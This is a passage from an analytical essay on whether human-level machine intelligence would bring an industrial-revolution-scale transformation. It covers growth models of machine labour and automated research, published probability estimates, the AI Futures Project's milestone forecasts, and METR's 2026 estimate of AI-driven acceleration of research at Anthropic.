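The larger gap is between the detailed definition and the rough one. Whether machines that met the jobs condition would cause a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution is an economic question. The wording matters because machines that could earn half of all wages would meet the condition, but most of the growth models behind the argument assume that machines can do all the work.

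The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which output comes from many tasks and each task is essential. As Davidson explains it, automating a fixed set of those tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays higher only if people keep automating a share of the remaining tasks, or if they automate everything. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, which covers "most" professions, could therefore arrive without meeting either condition. Grace and colleagues' HLMI meets the second because it covers every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from nearly the same idea, asking what would follow if machines could do every human task more cheaply. The argument from HLMI to TAI is strongest when HLMI is defined this way, but surveys that use this definition also give later dates for its arrival.

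### When money can buy labour

If a bakery keeps buying ovens without hiring more bakers, each new oven adds less bread than the last, and eventually another oven isn't worth its price. Whole economies face the same limit. They can turn output into more equipment but not into more workers, at least not quickly, so investment alone does not keep them growing. Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it, which is true today of capital but not of labour. If machines could do everything that workers do, labour would become accumulable too, and the bakery could buy machines to tend its new ovens.

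A small model is enough to see what this does to growth. Let *K* be the value of everything used in production, including buildings, tools and machine workers, and let *a* be the output that each unit of *K* yields in a year. Output is then *a* × *K*. People save a share *s* of output and invest it in more capital, while a share *d* of the existing capital wears out. Over a year, capital gains *s* × *a* × *K* and loses *d* × *K*. Dividing the difference by *K* gives the growth rate:

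*g* = *s* × *a* − *d*

Capital grows at a rate equal to the saving rate times output per unit of capital, *a*, minus the depreciation rate. Output grows at the same rate as capital so long as *a* stays constant. In today's economy, *a* falls as more equipment is added for a fixed number of workers. Once money can buy machine workers as well as equipment, an economy can increase both in proportion, and *a* need not fall.

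Suppose people save 25 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year.

| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 25% saving | Doubling time | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years | 8.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 3.8 years | 35% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 2.6 years | 51% |

An output of 1/3 per unit of capital is close to the figure for a rich country now. Erdil and Besiroglu put the capital stock of the United States at $70 trillion, and the country's yearly output is somewhat more than a third of that. So machines could take over every job in the economy and growth could still be about 3 per cent. That growth would come from investment alone, without new ideas or population growth, whereas an ordinary economy that had neither would eventually stop growing. But nobody would see a change on the scale of the industrial revolution in the growth statistics. With an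 output of 1 per unit of capital, the same saving rate gives 20 per cent growth, and the economy doubles in under four years.

The two cases differ in the price of a machine worker. If machine workers are cheap, a given sum buys many of them and each unit of capital yields a lot of output. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that labour accounts for 70 per cent of production, a standard figure, and equipment for the rest. Output per unit of capital is then proportional to *c*^(−0.7), where *c* is the cost of a machine that does one person's work. To raise output per unit of capital from 1/3 to 1, *c* must fall by a factor of about 4.8.

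Some of the definitions in use also differ by roughly a factor of five in price. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI may cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas Grace and colleagues' HLMI must cost less than human labour. A forecaster who treats the two as equivalent could be conflating 3 per cent growth with 20 per cent growth. For the same reason, it matters that Müller and Bostrom left cost out of their definition.

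Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap the machines would have to be. In their model, growth passes 30 per cent a year if a machine worker costs no more than

*s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

With a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Their best guess was that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and they calculated that this much computing power would also cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. On these estimates, explosive growth is just possible at a saving rate common in Western countries.

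That agreement is fragile because Erdil and Besiroglu's guess about the brain's computation is very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they guess, a machine worker would cost $150,000, which meets the limit only if people save everything they produce. They accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 also looks closer to the cost of running a machine worker for a year than to the cost of buying one. The chip in their example costs $60,000 with three years of electricity and does the work of 1.6 brains, which comes to $37,500 for each machine worker. At that price the required saving rate is about 38 per cent, which some East Asian countries have reached but Western ones have not. Their estimate also leaves out robot bodies. They mention that an industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000, though mass production could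 lower that a lot.

Falling prices strengthen the argument more than these corrections weaken it. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it makes up the difference between $37,500 and $15,000 in a little over three years. As machines get cheaper, *a* keeps increasing, so growth also rises over time instead of settling at one rate. Davidson describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computer productivity doubles every two years, and fully automating labour with computers raises growth from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent.

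The model leaves out inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land. Davidson tested how much they matter with a deliberately cautious version. If land and other fixed inputs account for a tenth of production and machines for the rest, growth settles at nine times the rate at which technology improves the machines. Improvement of 1 per cent a year gives growth of 9 per cent, and 3 per cent gives 27. If fixed inputs account for a fifth, the multiple drops to four. Machine labour would therefore still raise growth, but limited land could easily keep it under 30 per cent.

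Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy stopped it, even if nobody learned to use either more efficiently. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the planet carries around a thousand times the energy people use. At 30 per cent a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years, so growth could last long enough to count as explosive, but the limits would soon matter.

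Another objection is that consumption might not keep up with output. When a population doubles, output can double because there are twice as many people to feed and house. Machine workers would be producing for the same number of people, so each person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some merit and would make explosive growth much harder to reach if machines could not also speed up research. But they reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

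Output can also grow faster than economic statistics show. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes human-level AI and dextrous robots building an industrial base that "grows itself", doubling many times without being limited by human labour. The paper's claim is about factories, goods and infrastructure. It explicitly excludes GDP, which could lag behind if prices collapsed in the fastest-growing industries. A forecaster who defined TAI by GDP might therefore miss a plainly visible change in physical output.

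None of this would happen as soon as HLMI arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, a small addition to a workforce of billions, so much more hardware would have to be built. In the growth models that Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 per cent, although he personally expected it to take years. A forecast date for HLMI could therefore be a decade or more too early as a forecast for the growth that follows.

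### When machines do the research

With machine labour alone, growth is faster but steady. Research is what could make it accelerate. Economists usually describe the growth of ideas with an equation of this form:

growth rate of productivity = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−*b*)

Here *A* is productivity, meaning how much output a given set of machines and workers yields, *R* is the amount of research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less because some researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the pace of discovery. The exponent *b* represents diminishing returns to research. If it is positive, each further 1% gain in productivity takes more effort than the last. The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first.

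Diminishing returns appear to be steep. Erdil and Besiroglu use Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/*b* is about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, each time productivity doubles, research effort must grow almost ninefold to keep productivity growing at the same rate. As long as people do the research, progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If it grows by 4 per cent a year, productivity growth settles at about 1.3 per cent. Populations are growing more slowly than before, so Davidson expects growth to slow over this century unless something like AI changes this.

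Machine researchers change this because money can buy more of them. Suppose that society spends a fixed share of output on research and that machines do all the work, in research and everywhere else. If output rises by 10 per cent, research effort and capital each rise by 10 per cent too. The extra research raises productivity by about 3 per cent before new ideas become so much harder to find that progress returns to its old pace. If land accounts for a tenth of production, the extra capital adds 9 per cent to output. Together that makes about 12 per cent, which is more than the initial 10 per cent, so the next round is larger and growth accelerates. If fixed inputs accounted for 40 per cent of production instead, capital would add only 6 per cent, the total would be about 9 per cent, and each round would be smaller than the one before.

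More generally, write β for the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if

λ/*b* + β > 1

and fades if the sum is below 1. With λ/*b* at 0.32, the dividing line for β is 0.68. Economists have a reason to expect β to be close to 1 under full automation, since an exact copy of every factory and every machine worker ought to produce as much again. Today's economy is well short of the line. Capital's share of income, a usual stand-in for β while people still do the work, is 30 or 40 per cent, so the sum would be around 0.7 even if money could buy research effort as easily as it buys machines.

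Davidson reached nearly the same threshold, about two thirds, with a different set of models. He also relied on Bloom and colleagues' data, so his result gives only limited extra support for that threshold. If λ/*b* were actually 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate, and even a modest role for land would prevent that.

Most of Davidson's confidence in the mechanism comes from history. World output first grew by more than 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 per cent around 1400, and by more than 3 per cent shortly after 1900. His explanation is that for most of that time, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, parents in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the link between output and population. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly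 constant since. Machine workers would restore the link because more output would pay for more of them.

The economist Michael Kremer found some support for this in a natural experiment that Davidson recounts. Rising seas separated Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island about 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But five cases are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Figures for ancient output are little better than guesses, and a slow rise followed by one jump around the industrial revolution would fit them about as well as a steady acceleration. A model that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the whole record implies that output should already be growing at about 7 per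 cent a year. Actual growth is slower, which the fall in birth rates would explain.

In the standard models, machine researchers probably could not bring about a transformation while people still did all the other work. Davidson's analysis of Aghion, Jones and Jones's equations implies that λ/*b* would have to exceed 1 by itself, about three times Bloom and colleagues' estimate. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it in isolation. The case for a transformation therefore depends more on machine labour than on automated research, although public discussion tends to focus on AI that improves itself.

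More recent work divides research into sectors, which makes research look more powerful. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which progress in one field, such as software, raises the productivity of research in others, such as chip design. Higher output also pays for more research, as in the simpler model. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the model rises without limit. This result is only as reliable as the assumption that AI, a young field, will keep progressing at its recent pace.

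Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier and less mathematical piece, gives the odds that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating on its own. The odds are about 50 per cent for better software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology, and about 80 per cent for making more chips. The loop with the highest odds, in which AI helps to expand the supply of hardware it runs on, is the one most like buying labour.

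All these models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this. The assumption may be about right when a laboratory grows from 50 chemists to 100. It is hard to believe when a billion machine chemists become two billion, because they would have to find two billion useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results. In the equation, λ would get smaller as research grew. The author still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but doesn't accept the usual evidence for it, which comes from a time when researchers were scarce.

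### How likely the authors think it is

Davidson built his estimate from a chain of questions about AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. He thought such AI would soon lead to capable robots.

| Question | Davidson's probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| Will such AI exist by 2080? | 45% |
| If so, would it tend to cause explosive growth, leaving aside unforeseen bottlenecks? | 80% |
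| Would growth escape those bottlenecks? | 75% |
| Explosive growth, given such AI (80% × 75%) | 60% |
| Explosive growth by 2100 without such AI | 2% |
| Explosive growth by 2100, overall | about 30% |

Surveys of HLMI played a small part in this. Davidson thought the surveys alone would justify a probability of 45 per cent by 2080, but in his answer to the first question he gave them only 15 per cent of the weight and Cotra's work 70 per cent. That answer is also the one most in need of revision, since he gave it in 2021. Someone who now thought such AI 90 per cent likely by 2080, but otherwise agreed with Davidson, would put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 54 per cent.

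He wrote that his overall figure might have been as low as 15 per cent or as high as 60 on another day. He also wrote that if he had judged the 60 per cent estimate in one go, he would have said about 75. He gave only about 8 per cent to a long spell of growth between 5 and 30 per cent, and about 40 per cent to growth that slows down. On this view, the world will probably either grow explosively with the machines or grow more slowly than it does now without them.

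Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and call any figure below 20 per cent "unreasonably low". They cite Davidson's estimate of 30 per cent as if it also assumed advanced AI, but his estimate on that assumption is 60 per cent. The two reports are therefore closer than the citation suggests.

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are consistent with their judging each of the nine objections either "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, because the small chances add up. If each of the five "unlikely" objections had a 12 per cent chance of being decisive, each of the four "very unlikely" ones had a 3 per cent chance, and all were independent, the chance that none was decisive would be about 47 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are not in fact independent. If machine intelligence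 is very good at getting round obstacles, it will probably get round several, which makes it more likely that all nine objections fail together.

They take regulation seriously but doubt that it would hold for decades. They expect it to slow AI without stopping it, as arms control has done with the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries that held back would give up wealth and military power. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain repealed the laws in the 1840s. The comparison is loose because Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it freely at home, whereas a government that feared AI would also be trying to limit its use at home.

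Erdil and Besiroglu also consider that automation might take a long time, with physical work coming last. If full automation eventually raised output ten-thousandfold, and the increase were spread evenly over 80 years, growth would average 12 per cent a year and never count as explosive. They think automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest plausible pace. Over 35 years, growth would average 30 per cent a year.

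Several of the objections to explosive growth hardly count against TAI in Karnofsky's rough sense. Land, slow investment and gradual automation might all keep annual growth below 30 per cent but still leave it far above 3 per cent. An economy that grew by 12 per cent a year for 80 years would have changed more than any economy in history. The probability of TAI given HLMI should therefore be higher than the figures in either report.

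Most economists would give lower figures. In the largest survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. The survey showed them only twentieth-century growth data and did not mention AI, so it is unclear how many had considered machines that replace workers and rejected the idea.

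Economists who have since modelled AI directly do not agree either. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that their model of AI automation produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also let machines take over both production and research, but an early version found output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, because the tasks still left to people hold back the rest. This result is mostly about the period before full automation, and it doesn't contradict the argument about what happens once automation is complete. Growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, while the blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then. The difference is largely because Bayesian Investor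 thinks automation will come sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu list findings that would change their estimate. An account of economic history that explained the record equally well without relying on population and ideas would weaken the argument from research. So would evidence that societies have often blocked very valuable inventions for decades. A careful study of the cost of robots, or a better idea of how much more superhuman intelligence would be worth, could raise or lower their estimate. They would also lower it if early AI systems were so unreliable that companies lost money by using them, because adoption would then be slow even without regulation.

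The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the American economy was heading for explosive growth driven by information technology, using data up to 2014. Five were negative, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Davidson took these results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not after. One sign of explosive growth that he considered was the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was about 40 per cent when he wrote. In one of his models, growth starts to accelerate once that share passes 75 per cent in both production and research.

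## The view that a transformation could come first

Most growth models that connect HLMI with a transformation start from machines that can do all human work, but the industrial revolution began with machines that could do very little of it. A steam engine could pump water or turn a shaft, and people did nearly everything else. If AI could change the world on that scale while most human work was still beyond it, a date for HLMI would be a poor guide to the date of the change, and a government that waited for HLMI before preparing would start too late.

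### A few powerful abilities

Karnofsky thought that new technologies and ideas had largely driven both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions, so AI that was good at producing them might cause another, even if it could do little else. He wanted the definition of TAI to cover specialised systems for science or surveillance partly because their benefits and risks could matter a great deal even if they differed from those of a superintelligence. For example, a system that can only do surveillance could help a government stay in power indefinitely, though it will not take over a laboratory.

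These routes change the arithmetic of forecasting. Let *h* be the chance that HLMI exists by some year, *q* the chance that HLMI would count as TAI, and *r* the chance of TAI by that year if HLMI has not arrived. Then

P(TAI by that year) = *q* × *h* + *r* × (1 − *h*).

Suppose the chance of TAI is 80 per cent if HLMI is developed and 10 per cent if it is not. If the chance of HLMI is 50 per cent, the overall chance of TAI is 45 per cent, with only 5 percentage points coming from routes without HLMI. If the chance of HLMI is 10 per cent, the overall chance of TAI is 17 per cent, with 9 points coming from those routes. People who think HLMI is far off therefore have the most reason to study the alternatives, but surveys of HLMI cannot help them because these surveys don't estimate the chance of TAI without HLMI.

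Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that terms such as HLMI and AGI focus most concern on systems that are human-like or very general. They note that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, thought differently. In 1965 he foresaw machines that could replace people in any role in an organisation, but discussed them in purely economic terms. They also doubt that any technology has ever caused a radical transformation alone. Past transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies, and AI is more like a cluster than a single technology such as the steam engine, since one set of methods produces language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. Several such technologies might together transform society even if none of them were human-like.

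They named offline reinforcement learning and large language models as technologies that might have effects on the scale of electricity. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to make decisions from existing records instead of by trial and error. Language models have since spread widely, but they have also become the main approach to building general systems, so they are no longer a good example of a technology that could have wide impact without human-like ability.

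### Many services instead of one machine

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the most developed account of advanced AI without a general machine in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to build AI as services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or checking a circuit design. Services can also do parts of the work of developing new services. As developers automate more of that work, they can add services faster, until the collection covers practically every task, including the making of further services. No single system needs all the abilities or any long-term aims of its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow this process, with people still taking part in each round of improvement, as one way AI could come to replace most current jobs and reach the highest of their three levels.

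Whether this is a transformation without HLMI depends on the definition. A complete collection of services would be HLMI as *Forecasting AI Progress* defines it, so the case for a transformation coming first is stronger for the years before the collection is complete. Services that could do the work that earns half of all wages would meet Karnofsky's jobs condition, even if they were still far short of the 90 per cent of tasks required for HLMI under that definition and no single machine was as versatile as a person.

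Since Drexler wrote, developers have mostly trained single large models and adapted each to thousands of uses, because that has proved easier than building each service separately. This makes it less likely that a broad collection of narrow systems will arrive long before a general one.

### Automating AI research first

Forecasters now focus mostly on a route that begins inside AI companies. AI research consists largely of writing code, choosing experiments and running them. It needs no robots, and a company can automate it without persuading any customer to change. If machines took over this work, they could build better machines, which could then take over other fields.

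Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a detailed story, *AI 2027*, in which companies go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. At the time of publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later.

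The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, forecasts three milestones in this order:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
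- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two milestones concern one industry, and a company could reach either without dismissing anyone, because the test is what it would prefer if it had to choose. With an automated coder, people may still decide what to try next. A SAR needs what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to pick experiments that will prove useful. TED-AI comes close to HLMI as the same group defines it, but it would not meet the definition used by Grace and colleagues, which also includes physical work.

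In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when an automated coder would arrive from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Let *u* be the present speed-up, *U* the speed-up at which the milestone arrives, and *D* the time that *u* − 1 takes to double. The wait is then

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *D*, which gives a wait of about 21 months and a date of May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4 in an internal survey. With the other guesses unchanged, starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

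After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of an automated coder by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would come after October 2070. Three months later, all three expected the harder milestone, a SAR, in 2027.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines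 scores on many benchmarks into one number.

On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounded the result to "around twice" for well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

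METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that is right and the total speed-up is *s*, the speed-up due to AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × (*s* − 1). When *s* is 1.9, this gives about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project later used.

| Basis of the estimate | Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
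| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The 80 per cent matters as much as the benchmark scores, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Automated research need not have contributed to that change. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the new acceleration, and it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the current pace to AI, so outsiders cannot check most of the basis for that guess.

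*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) provides some indirect support. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She calculated how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Computing power contributes some of the progress whatever the researchers do, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. If computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times for a speedup of two to three. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settled on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

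The match is less reassuring than it looks, because people disagree about how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. In April 2026, when its staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. By that estimate, a twelvefold gain would be far too small. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that speeding up labour fortyfold would do much more than double progress, which is closer to Cotra's view. Anthropic's position has also changed. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that the acceleration was not yet twofold, but in the private version of the same document put it just below twofold and allowed that it might be higher.

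### The forecasts for 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, they had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The new post uses several methods to forecast a SAR.

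| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
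| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. Several use METR's estimate or the reports of Anthropic's staff, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. The full model also gives a later date if AI was already speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May, because growth since then would have been slower. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. It also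 could not firmly explain why its earlier model had been wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the odds of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below even and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Forecasts of accelerating growth are very sensitive to small errors in the rate, so people with nearly the same evidence can easily disagree by this much.

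### Whether HLMI would follow soon anyway

One objection is that automated research leads to HLMI. Mowshowitz expects a company with a SAR to use it to build better AI, and so to reach TED-AI quickly. Research would then be automated before most other work, but HLMI and the transformation would still arrive close together.

Standard growth models support this reply, because in them automating research probably does not cause explosive growth while people do all the other work. A SAR would therefore transform the economy mainly by helping to create machines that can do that other work, which makes it a step towards HLMI. Anyone who expects the transformation to show up in economic output can still use HLMI as a rough guide, as long as the gap between the milestones is short.

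The gap could be longer for HLMI that includes physical work. A SAR might design an excellent robot, but someone would still have to build factories and mass-produce it. During those years, TED-AI might transform science, finance and government before machines could meet Grace and colleagues' definition.

Even a short gap matters to anyone who wants a warning. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial slowdown before a SAR exists, because they think companies are not on track to make one safe. If they are right, the important decisions come before TED-AI, and waiting for HLMI would waste the time available to make them. The earlier signs are also easy to miss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible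 that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The reply fails for routes that do not lead to HLMI, such as surveillance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that governments with enough money could already carry out widespread surveillance with the AI of the time, and that whether they did would depend more on politics than on technology. They put this on their lowest level of transformation, but acknowledged that the effects would be much wider if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. A system that recognises faces and flags conversations does not design better AI. A government that used one to secure its power might even restrict AI research, which could delay HLMI by a long time or prevent it.

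Autonomous weapons could also cause a transformation without HLMI. If they set off a war between great powers, the war could reshape the world and destroy the chip factories that HLMI depends on.

The most hopeful case is an AI that excels at a single decisive science. A system that could design proteins far better than any biologist, but could not write a contract or run a shop, might remake medicine, farming and materials production over a few decades. That success would not bring HLMI closer, except perhaps by making the world richer. In all three cases, knowing the date of HLMI would barely help to predict the date of the transformation.

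### The argument from missing disruption

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which mapped the assumptions behind arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that if HLMI were near, AI would already be causing more disruption than is now visible. According to this argument, machines would gradually become able to do a tenth of all work, then a third, and eventually all of it, and each stage should disturb wages, companies and politics. The argument also assumes that large effects come before HLMI, but it concludes that both are still some way off.

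How strongly a quiet economy suggests that HLMI is not near depends on the route to HLMI. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent chance that HLMI is near, and thinks the economy would have an 80 per cent chance of looking quiet if HLMI were far off. If AI were spreading gradually through every industry, the economy might have only a 10 per cent chance of looking quiet shortly before HLMI. Seeing no disruption would then lower the chance that HLMI is near to 11 per cent. But if companies automate AI research first, the economy might easily look quiet until very late. If the chance of that is 60 per cent, seeing no disruption lowers the chance that HLMI is near only to 43 per cent.

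In 2026 there is plenty of disruption where the research-first route predicts it. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had reached the $10 billion range.

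Revenue of $10 billion is about a hundredth of one per cent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, too little to notice in the growth statistics. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would equal about 1 per cent of world output after two years and about 10 per cent after three. No company can sustain that growth for long, but at that rate a change that economists can barely measure could become obvious to everyone within a few years.

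The public also sees the disruption late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could be consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. The absence of wider disruption is still reasonable evidence that machines able to do nearly every job, including physical ones, are not about to arrive. It is much weaker evidence against a SAR arriving soon, because a SAR could exist inside one company before most workplaces had changed.

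## The view that a transformation would follow slowly, if at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think the existence of HLMI would not be enough to change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they do not use the word to mean minor. In his 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

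He even agrees, in one sense, with people who say AGI is already here. He argues that today's models could do far more useful work than they do now, and that the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. He thinks people will overcome these obstacles over a couple of decades even if the models stop improving, and that no single new model will speed this up. On this view, building HLMI would not remove the main obstacles to a transformation.

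### From a model to a changed economy

The argument draws on research into how innovations spread. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about the dispute, lists the steps as inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the factors that limit its speed.

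| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work before a product is usable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

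The stages also feed back into each other. Narayanan thinks that models have already learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which they can do only where people have adopted them. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

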